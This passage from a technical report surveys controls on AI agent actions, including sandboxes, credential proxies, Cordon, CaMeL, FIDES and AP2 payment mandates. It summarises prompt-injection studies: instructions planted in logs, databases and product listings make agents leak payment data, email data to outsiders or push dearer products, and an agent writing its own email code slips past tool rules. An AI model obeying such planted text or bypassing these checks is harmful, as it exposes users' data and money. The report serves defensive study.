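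EBL-Core also cancels outstanding grants whenever the policy changes, even if the new version would allow the same payment. This is safe, but a company that edits its policies often will have to ask people to approve the same things again, and they may stop reading the requests.

A grant guarantees only that the executed action matches the approved one. If the person approved a fraudulent payment, the system will carry it out exactly as approved.

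### What published guidance recommends

Published guidance agrees that risky actions need a check before they run, but differs on how specific it is about the step.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the most specific advice. It advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, because in OpenAI's agent toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the exact proposed action and denying the action if the review times out. OpenAI gives no measurements, but Lim and colleagues' experiment supports the advice about where to put the check.

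Under Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three, so it needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule helps a designer decide whether an agent needs a gate, but it applies to the whole session and does not determine which calls the gate should stop.

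The security organisation OWASP lists risks in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, including, in Uchibeke's summary, hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. A rule engine is relevant to all of them. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative covering industry standards, shared protocols and security research. The initiative is a programme for developing standards, so it does not yet give companies a finished standard to comply with.

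Uchibeke also cites guidance from Nvidia, which recommends asking the user for fresh confirmation of each dangerous action. The Claude Code testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which is evidence against relying on this. Nvidia also recommends running agents in fully virtualised environments, because an application cannot observe what happens after it hands control to another process.

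### Code that never reaches the hook

That loss of visibility is the main weakness of every rule engine described here. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email, which bypasses the rules on the official email tool. The hook receives only a call to run some code, so it would have to analyze the code to detect the email.

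The tests of rule engines mostly avoid agents that can run arbitrary code. AgentDojo has no general tool for running code. Toolathlon has one, but Tiffany and colleagues switched it off for all agents and had Sapien restrict which commands the terminal tool could run. The test results therefore apply to agents with narrow tools. A coding agent can do little without a shell, so it needs some other protection.

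**Confinement by the operating system** applies to whatever the agent starts, including scripts it writes itself. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hinders agents. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy that limited network connections to an approved list, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

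Every agent's task success fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost. Seven of the tasks could not be solved without breaking the policy. The agents had no warning of the restrictions and discovered each one through an error, so a company that describes its limits to the agent might pay less.

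These figures measure only the downside of confinement, because the study did not count prevented attacks. Confinement also controls access only by file and network address. If PocketOS's agent had needed to reach Railway for its work, Railway's address would have been on the approved list, and confinement would have allowed the deletion request sent there.

**Keeping the credential away from the agent** deals with that request, as it does with scripted payments. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda built a proxy that holds the key, enforces the policy and removes protected data from the service's replies. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP that combines this with binding approval. A custodian holds the credentials and performs an operation only if it matches the description the user approved.

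Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on imitations of the workplace services Jira and ServiceNow. In their main comparison, agents exposed protected data or completed a forbidden action in 57.6% of trials without the proxy and 0.2% with it. Agents also fulfilled fewer requests with the proxy, 60.9% compared with 79.1%. But the share they fulfilled both usefully and safely rose by about 22 points in a weighted comparison, so many of the completions without the proxy must have broken a rule.

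Four answers still contained an exact protected value that the proxy had withheld, because the agent had reconstructed it from other information. In another trial, an agent worked out protected information from the number of rows returned. The trials did not cover approvals that stay pending for a long time or the write controls Redpanda uses in production. The result is therefore strong evidence about reading data through a proxy but weaker evidence about payments.

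## Sending a message: Cordon and the origin of what is sent

A rule on a single call can cap a payment, but it does little against a harmful message when every call behind it is permitted. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads application logs that happen to contain an API key. It runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and posts an update for the on-call engineers on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs the logs and the engineers want the update. The harm arises only if the key passes from the log into the summary and then into the channel.

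The leak of a key is partly compensable because the company can replace the key, but it cannot do this for a leaked fact, such as the name of a customer who has lost data.

### Two histories that look the same

Chen and colleagues explain formally why common controls miss such leaks. They write everything that happens during a task as a history H, a sequence of events such as tool calls, results and approvals. A control M receives only part of the history, which they call its projection, π_M(H). Take a history H that ends in a harmful message and another, H′, that ends in a harmless one. If

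π_M(H) = π_M(H′),

then M receives exactly the same evidence in both cases and has no basis for treating them differently. It either blocks the harmless message or releases the harmful one.

Deciding at random doesn't help. If M releases messages in such cases with probability p, its false-negative rate on them is p and its false-positive rate is 1 − p, so the two always add up to 1. The two error rates of Claude Code's classifier also added up to about 1 on AmPermBench.

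The same reasoning applies to three common controls:

| Control | What it receives | What it cannot distinguish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output filter | The text of the message | A sentence taken from a confidential log and the same sentence taken from a public status page |
| Rule on the tool and channel | The name of the tool and the channel | A post that contains a secret and one that doesn't |
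| Sandbox | The files a process opens and the addresses it contacts | Slack traffic that carries a secret and Slack traffic that doesn't |

An API key is the easiest secret for an output filter to catch. Many keys have a recognisable format, and a thief needs the exact key, so a summary that only describes it doesn't expose it. The filter can still miss a key that has been encoded or split across two messages, or a secret fact that has been reworded.

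The argument proves that a control must make mistakes on such pairs of histories, but not that the pairs are common. A company whose only secrets are passwords and keys may lose little by relying on a filter.

### How Cordon holds a message

Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, gives the control a larger projection. It runs at the point where the agent's software passes calls to tools, and treats the whole task as one transaction. In the outage example, it would work like this:

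1. The agent reads the logs. Cordon gives the result an identifier and records that it contains a secret.
2. The agent runs commands to summarise the failures. They run in a temporary copy of the workspace, by default without network access. Cordon records that the summary came from the logs.
3. The agent writes the note. The file goes into a shadow copy, which the agent can read back while the real workspace stays unchanged.
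4. The agent posts to Slack. Cordon puts the message in an outbox, together with its destination, its lineage and whether anyone has approved it.
5. Cordon validates the task as a whole. It finds a path from the logs to the summary to the Slack message, and checks whether the channel may receive material derived from that secret.
6. If the task passes, Cordon copies the local changes into the real workspace and releases the message. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the message.

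Cordon can also hold a message for a person to approve. The approval covers only that message, its destination and a limited time.

The outbox is a form of staging, like Railway's delayed deletion, but Cordon doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem during the wait. Its drawback is that a held message gets no reply. An agent that has to ask a colleague which server to restart needs the answer to finish the task, so the question must be sent before Cordon can validate the rest.

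Cordon also requires a description of each tool's effects. It rejects tools without one, or else records that an action crossed the boundary without protection. The record helps an investigator later but does not stop the action.

### What a transaction can take back

For local files, Cordon offers guarantees similar to a database's. Other programs don't see the agent's changes until the commit. The changes take effect together or not at all, and an abort restores the earlier state. If Cordon crashes during a commit, it can finish or undo the commit using a list of changes that it wrote beforehand.

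None of this applies to a message after release. If a task has two messages in the outbox and the second fails to send, Cordon cannot withdraw the first. If Cordon crashes just after sending a message, it may be unable to determine whether the message arrived. To avoid sending it twice, Cordon does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed, even though the message may be lost.

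Databases and payment services usually prevent duplicates by giving each request an identifier that stays the same when a program retries it. Zhou and Zhang point out that this works less well for agents. After a timeout, an agent may plan again and reword the message, split it in two or use a different tool, so the new attempt no longer matches the old identifier. They add that withdrawing the agent's permission blocks a retry, but somebody still has to ask the receiving service whether the original request went through.

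### The test on 45 workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. They built the workflows by combining nine kinds of existing control with five kinds of risk. They compared Cordon with adapters they wrote to imitate the existing controls.

| | Stopped before commit | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
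| Existing kinds of control | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Cordon's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks that span several steps, which are the risks Cordon targets. The adapters stand in for real products, which the products' makers might have configured better. Each kind of control was also tested on only five of the workflows, so the 14 does not show what a company would catch by using a sandbox, a filter and call rules together. All runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

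The score is also weak evidence about lineage in particular, because only 18 workflows, covering two of the five risks, involve sending secrets out. The other 27 involve writing to sensitive files or deleting many files at once. In one of these, a routine-looking helper command adds a line to a file that controls remote logins. Cordon caught it because the change appeared in the shadow copy, and a system that ran the command in a trial container could have caught it the same way.

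A stopped action can also be one that Cordon only held for approval. The runs where the test setup approved every request had 45 approval events. A real approver as inattentive as most of the Claude Code testers could release the leak.

Cordon's effect on running time depends on whether one counts the wait for approval. Without it, the mean time per task fell by 24.6% to 27.9%. With it, the results were:

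| Response to approval requests | Mean time per task | Change in time | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | | 1.89 million |
| Approve all | 31.35 s | +22.7% | 1.36 million |
| Reject risky actions | 23.64 s | −7.5% | 1.42 million |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | +21.8% | 1.45 million |

Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to Cordon cutting off long unsafe runs. That does not explain why the runs in which every request was approved used the fewest tokens. Their explanation also suggests that Cordon would save little on harmless tasks, since it should not need to cut them short.

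The Cordon evaluation measured only task success on harmless tasks. The success rate rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on a subset of τ-bench, which tests customer service tasks, and stayed at 100% on a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. An agent can succeed at a task even if Cordon holds several of its messages unnecessarily, so these scores do not give a false-positive rate.

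A separate test of rollback used five scripted failures, each run three times. Cordon undid the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no stray differences, and the task could resume in all 15 trials. The version control program Git took 11 to 22 milliseconds. Its ordinary restore and reset commands left dozens of stray differences, and no task could resume. With a reset followed by a clean-up, 12 of 15 could resume. But Cordon prepares for a rollback in advance, and when the measurement included the failed step and the check that work could continue, Cordon took 179 milliseconds and Git 100 to 111. Cordon's complete rollback is a more useful result than its speed, because these differences in time hardly matter in a 25-second task.

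The evaluation does not measure how often Cordon's lineage records are right. Cordon can reliably record that a command took a particular file as input, but it is much harder to establish which of the things an agent read influenced a sentence it wrote.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids part of this difficulty by keeping the data away from the model that plans. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A planning model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads emails, logs or web pages. A quarantined model reads them but has no tools.

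The planning model writes its plan as a program. For the outage, it could be:

```
logs = read_logs("checkout")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise the failures", logs)
post_message(channel="on-call", text=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records that the summary depends on the logs. Before posting the message, it checks a policy, which might require everyone in the channel to have permission to read the logs. An instruction hidden in the logs can distort the summary, but it cannot add a line to the program or change the channel.

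The attacker can still change any value that the program takes from untrusted text. In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder, and a malicious email could supply the attacker's address instead. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the email, so a policy can require either a known address or the user's approval. The payment gate in the invoice example had no such record.

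CaMeL's lineage is more exact than a record compiled while an ordinary agent works, because the program determines which values each step can use. But the planning model has to write the program before anyone knows what the data contains, so CaMeL suits a request to summarise the logs and post the result, but not one to fix whatever the logs reveal.

This restriction can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes and increase the number of tokens it uses. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response from the security company SentinelAI, put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, defences of this type have lowered task completion on that benchmark by up to 30%. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found that, with GPT-4o, the median task under CaMeL needed 2.82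 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

The separation can fail when agents pass work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to a third that could send messages. The first two agents followed their plans exactly. The third treated everything it received as instructions from its user, including text that an attacker had planted in the database. It sent the summary as asked, but also emailed the data to an outsider.

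Peters-Gill and colleagues propose an extension, multi-CaMeL, that sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap between agents is therefore real, but few of the benchmark's attacks exploited it. The agents ran without policies on outgoing data, and a rule that allowed only known recipients might have stopped the email.

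**Agents that use a screen** are harder to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program with branches for every situation it expected, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average plan had 41 tool calls, versus 5 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

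An attacker could not add steps to these plans, but a misleading image or button could fool the model that reads the screen and make the program take a branch written for a different situation. CaMeL's policies are little help here because the effect of a click can't be determined from the click itself.

### Letting the agent read, and labelling what it writes

Microsoft's FIDES gives the planning model more freedom. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether the data comes from a trusted source and one for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Information-flow control uses these labels to restrict where data may go, even after a program has processed it.

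When a model combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything based partly on untrusted text is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the logs, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a customer's contract, then only Ben and Chloe may read a message based on both:

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}.

FIDES checks these labels before a tool runs. It can require that the decision to send a message did not depend on untrusted text, and that every recipient is allowed to read the contents.

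FIDES keeps the planning model's own label from becoming too strict by hiding restricted results in named variables, which the model can pass to tools without reading. If the model opens a variable, everything it writes afterwards carries that variable's label. The model can also ask a quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether an email mentions an outage. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little for a hidden instruction, so a policy may treat it more leniently.

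Even a one-bit answer from a source can be harmful. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release. A "yes" can cause confidential data to leave the company, so the system also has to check whether the source has the authority to approve a release.

With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a simpler labelling agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

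Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made such systems look worse than they are. The studies counted a task as failed if the protected agent needed a person's approval, but let the unprotected agent act without any. In practice, a company would probably make the unprotected agent ask before every consequential action. They therefore measured how many approvals each agent needed on AgentDojo, here with the model o3-mini:

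| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Uses labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the model the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. The user has fewer decisions to make, but each carries more risk, because a user who overlooks one malicious line in the email also approves any actions that result from it.

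### Why labels are both too broad and incomplete

Everything in a model's context may influence what it writes. If an agent has read a confidential log, twenty web pages and a contract, nobody can reliably determine which of them influenced a given sentence. The cautious approach is to give the sentence the labels of all of them. As the task continues, the labels accumulate until hardly anyone may receive what the agent writes, a problem known as label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that once every piece of data is labelled "everything", the labels serve no purpose.

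Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread of sensitive labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label. The label spread less when agents could pass data directly to the agent that needed it than when a coordinator relayed everything. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls under the sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher with relaying. Giving the sensitive tools to a dedicated agent also reduced the spread.

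No arrangement stopped the spread, partly because the simulation used no language model and had no way to remove a label. The simulation is more informative about how much the arrangement matters, although adding agents also adds connections that the company has to monitor.

Broad labels can still miss some leaks. For example, an agent might post "all clear" only when a confidential log contains no sign of a break-in. The post quotes nothing from the log, but a missing post suggests that the log does contain such a sign. Tallam and Miller describe a similar leak in which a program fetches a web page a secret number of times, and anyone with the site's access records can learn the number by counting the visits. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES does not prevent such indirect leaks. Preventing them would effectively mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

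*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured both kinds of error. It compared FIDES with its own system, NeuroTaint, on scenarios that its authors had designed:

| Scenarios | FIDES | NeuroTaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 in which no data reached the action | Flagged 94 | Flagged 1 |
| 40 in which data influenced the action indirectly | Missed 23 | Missed 3 |
| 14 harmless ones with several sources on the same topic | Flagged 9 | Flagged 14 |

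FIDES raised false alarms in two-thirds of the first group and missed more than half of the second, though it was not designed to catch indirect influence. NeuroTaint did far better on both, but it wrongly flagged all 14 cases in which sources only shared a topic. Those cases resemble a sentence that could have come from either a confidential log or a public status page.

Another approach limits which messages can influence a reply, rather than estimating which ones did. Costa and colleagues describe work that identifies the messages a reply seems to depend on, then has the model write the reply again with only those messages in its context. The new reply cannot depend directly on messages the model did not receive, so it can safely carry fewer labels. This requires extra model calls, and the reply may be worse if the selection left out something useful.

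### Checking a message against its sources

Even perfect lineage would not be enough to decide whether to release the Slack message. A summary that includes the API key and one that omits it have the same lineage, because both come from the same log. A rule based only on lineage must therefore block both or release both. Chen and colleagues' argument against other controls thus also applies to lineage. To release only the harmless summary, the company needs declassification, a procedure for deciding that something derived from a secret is no longer secret.

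*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) proposes FlowSeal, a check that uses both kinds of evidence. FlowSeal first uses cautious lineage tracking to collect every protected record that might have influenced a message. A checking model then compares the message with those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Because the model has the originals, it can recognise a paraphrase or a coded reference that an ordinary output filter would miss.

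By design, one would expect the three controls to differ as follows:

| Outgoing message | Output filter | Lineage rule | Check against the sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The key, copied exactly | Usually blocks | Blocks | Usually blocks |
| The key, encoded | Often releases | Blocks | May block |
| A confidential fact, reworded | Usually releases | Blocks | May block |
| A harmless summary of the same log | Releases | Blocks | Usually releases |

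The check against the sources lacks the lineage rule's certainty, because a language model makes the final decision and can be wrong. The check also has to read all the protected records, so it needs at least as much protection as they do. FlowSeal gives no reason when it blocks a message, to avoid disclosing anything about the records. But someone who submits many slightly different messages may still learn something about them from which messages it releases.

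A person can make the decision instead. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let Prudentia declassify data in general, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. They have the user approve each message. An approver who sees only the finished text has no more information than an output filter, so the request should also show which records the message came from.

Removing the API key before the agent reads the log is simpler. Millstone and colleagues' proxy can mask values in a tool's response, though they promise only best effort for patterns in free text. If the mask works, the agent cannot pass on the key from that log through Slack, a script or any other route, and it loses nothing it needs to explain the outage. Masking a customer's name is harder because the engineers may need the name and the agent may be able to work it out from the rest of the log.

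## Signing a payment: the Bybit theft and the Agent Payments Protocol

A click on "confirm" leaves little evidence of what the person approved. Payment systems that need better evidence use digital signatures, which anyone can check later. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit through a transaction that authorized signers had signed. Seven months later, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signatures to control what AI agents buy.

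### What a signature proves

A person who signs digitally has a private key, which they keep secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Software computes a signature σ from the private key sk and a message m, and anyone can check it with the public key pk:

σ = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(pk, m, σ) = valid or invalid

If someone changes a single byte of m, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes. A valid signature on an order to pay €1,200 to a certain account therefore proves that someone with access to the key approved exactly that order.

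A signature does not prove that the signer understood the order or had the facts needed to judge it. Most people cannot read the bytes they sign, so they rely on a screen to translate them. If the screen displays one payment and passes another to the key, the signature is valid for a payment the signer never saw. The signature also does not show whether the key was used by its owner, a thief, or a program with access to it.

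### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a wallet controlled by a program on that network. The program released money only after several authorised people had signed, using keys on separate hardware devices. On 21 February 2025 they signed what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's own wallets.

The signers reviewed the transaction on a web page run by Safe, which makes the wallet software. Attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. It displayed the routine transfer but sent a different transaction to the signing devices. The devices displayed technical data, but the signers could not tell from it what the transaction did. It replaced the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled, and they then emptied the wallet. The theft did not involve AI.

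Requiring several signatures protects against a stolen key or one dishonest employee. It also protects against carelessness if the signers make their mistakes independently. If each of three signers misses one false transaction in ten, only one in a thousand will get past all three. Bybit's signers checked the transaction at the last step and their signatures were genuine, but they all relied on the same false page, which the attackers controlled. Reading it more carefully would not have helped any of them.

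### Readable signing, simulation and limits in the wallet

**Readable signing** means that the signing device decodes the transaction itself and displays its meaning, such as the amount and the recipient. An altered web page cannot change that display. The device needs a trustworthy description of the program the transaction calls, and for an unfamiliar program it may have only raw data to show. In that case, refusing to sign is safer than letting people approve something they can't read.

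**Simulation** runs the transaction on a copy of the network's current state and reports what would change, much as Caper tests a shell command in a container. The simulator has to be independent of the page that proposes the transaction, or an attacker can falsify both. It also has to report changes to the wallet's program. A simulator that listed only changes in balances could have shown Bybit's signers nothing alarming, because the transaction they approved replaced the program and the money left afterwards.

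**Limits enforced by the wallet** don't rely on anyone reading the transaction correctly. The wallet can cap each payment, cap the daily total, or pay only listed recipients. These limits would not have prevented the Bybit theft if the signers could replace the program that enforced them. That would violate Anderson's requirement that the check be tamperproof. Replacing the program therefore needs a stricter control, such as a delay of several days.

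A wallet made for an agent has the same weakness if a small change to its rules can raise the total the agent may spend. If an agent may pay each of three suppliers up to $500 a week, adding a fourth raises the possible total from $1,500 to $2,000, even though the limit for each supplier stays the same. The payments company Dakota therefore requires a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments before anyone can add a payee to an agent's list. Swapping one payee for another counts as adding, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget. Removing a payee is always allowed, since it can only reduce what the agent may spend.

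### The parties and the mandates in AP2

AP2 lets merchants and payment companies check an agent's authority before they accept its order. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords, and two of the alliance's working groups will continue to standardise AP2. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version that Google released in April 2026, defines five roles:

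- The **shopping agent** finds products, assembles the order and carries out the purchase.
- The **merchant** sets the terms and supplies the goods.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the user's payment details.
- The **merchant's payment processor** processes the charge.
- The **trusted surface** is a screen that shows the user the terms and obtains their consent.

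One company may fill several roles. A language model normally runs the shopping agent, but the trusted surface must not use one. All verification must run in ordinary code, even when a model handles the rest of a role.

A mandate is a signed authorisation. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each has a closed form, which authorises one final purchase, and an open form, which sets limits for an agent that will buy while the user is away.

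| Mandate | Signed by, if the user is present | Signed by, if the user is absent | Checked by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Checkout | Not used | User | Merchant |
| Open Payment | Not used | User | Credential provider, processor and, where involved, card network |
| Closed Checkout | User | Agent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment | User | Agent | Credential provider, processor and, where involved, card network |

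The word "user" in this table needs a qualification, because AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key after the user has consented on its trusted surface. That signature proves that the company vouches for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence of consent than a signature from a key that only the user controls.

The 2025 version of AP2 had an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. The Intent Mandate set the conditions for purchases made in the user's absence, as the two open mandates now do. The Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of exact items and a price, as the closed Checkout Mandate now does. The old Payment Mandate was mainly used to tell the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. In version 0.2, it authorises the payment. Some 2026 security studies still use the older names, even for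 tests of the newer code.

AP2 works inside a shopping protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles catalogues and orders. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a merchant must refuse to complete an order that lacks a Checkout Mandate. But this rule applies only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support AP2, so it does not cover every purchase.

### A purchase with the user present

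AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses a pair of shoes costing $199 as its sample product. With the user present, a purchase works like this:

1. The user asks for shoes, and the agent assembles an order with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs a checkout, which states the item, the size, the price of $199, and the shipping and return terms.
3. The agent chooses one of the user's cards and drafts the two closed mandates. Both contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the merchant's checkout.
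4. The trusted surface displays the purchase. The user approves it, for example with a fingerprint reader, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token restricted to this purchase.
6. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the order it holds and passes the token to its processor.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the charge. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

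If the merchant raises the price to $299 after step 4, the new checkout has a different fingerprint and the mandates no longer match it. For the same reason, a thief who copies the Payment Mandate can't use it for another order. The agent also has no payment token until the credential provider has checked the mandate. Zhou and Zhang describe this arrangement, in which an intermediary holds the credential.

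The AP2 specification notes that an ordinary online checkout can often replace the whole exchange for this kind of purchase, because the user approves the final order.

### A purchase with the user absent

AP2's documentation also describes a user who wants an agent to buy shoes once the price drops below $100. Before leaving, the user has to approve limits that ordinary code can check. The open Checkout Mandate could list two acceptable merchants and styles, with a quantity of one. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits available for the payment, including an amount range, a set of payees, a total budget and how often the agent may pay. For the shoes, the maximum would be $99.99.

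The user signs both open mandates on the trusted surface. They contain the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them, and normally an expiry time. When the price falls, the merchant signs a checkout and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then compare the purchase with the limits:

| Checkout | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One red pair from a listed merchant, $95 | Accepted |
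| The same pair at $105 | Rejected because of the amount |
| The same pair at $95 from an unlisted merchant | Rejected because of the merchant |
| One red pair and one blue pair, $98 in total | Rejected because of the quantity |
| One red pair at $99, while the other listed merchant charges $80 | Accepted |

The last row is a poor purchase but an authorised one. The user could lower the limit, at the risk of buying nothing.

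A merchant that can't tell whether an order satisfies the limits can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase. AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. The sample mandate in the documentation lasts an hour. But a user waiting for a sale may need one that lasts weeks, and a hijacked agent could use it throughout that time.

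AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to stop the agent from buying the shoes twice, but it works only if the agent obeys it, and AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker. For a firm guarantee, a verifier has to record which mandates it has accepted. Each merchant knows only about its own orders, so the credential provider is better placed to notice a second purchase elsewhere.

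### Influencing the agent before anyone signs

An agent chooses a product by reading text that merchants wrote, before anyone signs a mandate. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether such text could mislead an agent. They built a shopping system on AP2's user-present design, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash running every agent, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes ten times in each condition.

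With ordinary listings, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When one product description contained an instruction to promote that product, the agent ranked it first all ten times. In a separate test, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' payment information, and the system disclosed some of it in two of ten attempts.

The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 72% to 100% for the first attack and 6% to 51% for the second. A top ranking also doesn't guarantee a purchase, because the user still has to approve the order. The study is better evidence that the attacks are possible than of how often they would work.

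Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran larger tests on Google's unmodified reference code for version 0.2, also with the user present. In all of their attacks, a malicious merchant planted text in product listings:

| Effect on the purchase | Scenarios | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent looked up another customer's payment details | 50 | 90% |
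| The signed order differed from the listing | 50 | 56% |
| The agent recommended a dearer product than it should have | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in the reference code, and the third is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three come from the most effective wording that Louck and colleagues found. Their first attempts at the first two attacks succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time.

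The first two attacks rely on instructions, which developers can train a model to ignore. The third uses only a claim, such as that the cheaper product has been discontinued and the more expensive one replaces it. An honest merchant might write the same sentence, and the agent would be right to act on it. The resulting order names a real product at its listed price, so a check on the order alone cannot distinguish an honest claim from a dishonest one. Chen and colleagues prove the general form of this limit.

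Results for this third attack varied widely between models:

| Model | Recommended the dearer product |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 5 often asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, or suggested a third product. So a model can treat a merchant's claim as something to verify. But AP2 cannot rely on this, because each company chooses its own model, and neither price nor general ability predicted which models would resist such claims.

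The weakness also exists outside AP2. The same kind of claim changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 trials on one unrelated agent framework and 29 of 30 on another. Without the claim, the choice never changed. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials in which testers pasted it into the chat. But it followed the same sentence in all 12 trials in which it fetched the sentence from a web page, which is how a shopping agent gets its product information.

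### How much the limits contain

AP2's designers do not claim to prevent such attacks. In their security document they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they rely on the limits in open mandates to bound the damage. Louck and colleagues tested this as well. They took harmful orders produced with 27 versions of various companies' models and applied two of AP2's limits to them, a list of payees and a maximum amount:

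| Change to the order | Orders | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment redirected to the attacker | 634 | The payee list rejected all |
| Price raised above the listing | 534 | A maximum equal to the requested price rejected all |
| Unwanted item added, total unchanged | 597 | The maximum accepted all |
| Dearer product substituted | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all, but a generous one did not |

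This is good evidence for the designers' approach, and AP2 could probably do better still. Louck and colleagues did not apply AP2's limit on items here, which rejects any order containing something the mandate does not list. As defined, that limit should have caught the added items that appeared as separate lines.

In Google's reference code, the agent used when the user is absent limits payments to a list of payees and an amount range. The agent used when the user is present sets no limits, and the verification code treats an empty list of limits as satisfied, so protection depends on the user checking the final order. The user may notice a strange payee or an extra item, but is less likely to notice that the agent passed over a cheaper product unless the screen also shows the alternatives.

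No limit in a mandate can apply when the agent looks up payment details, because the agent does this before there is an order to sign.

### A defence that compares the order with the listing

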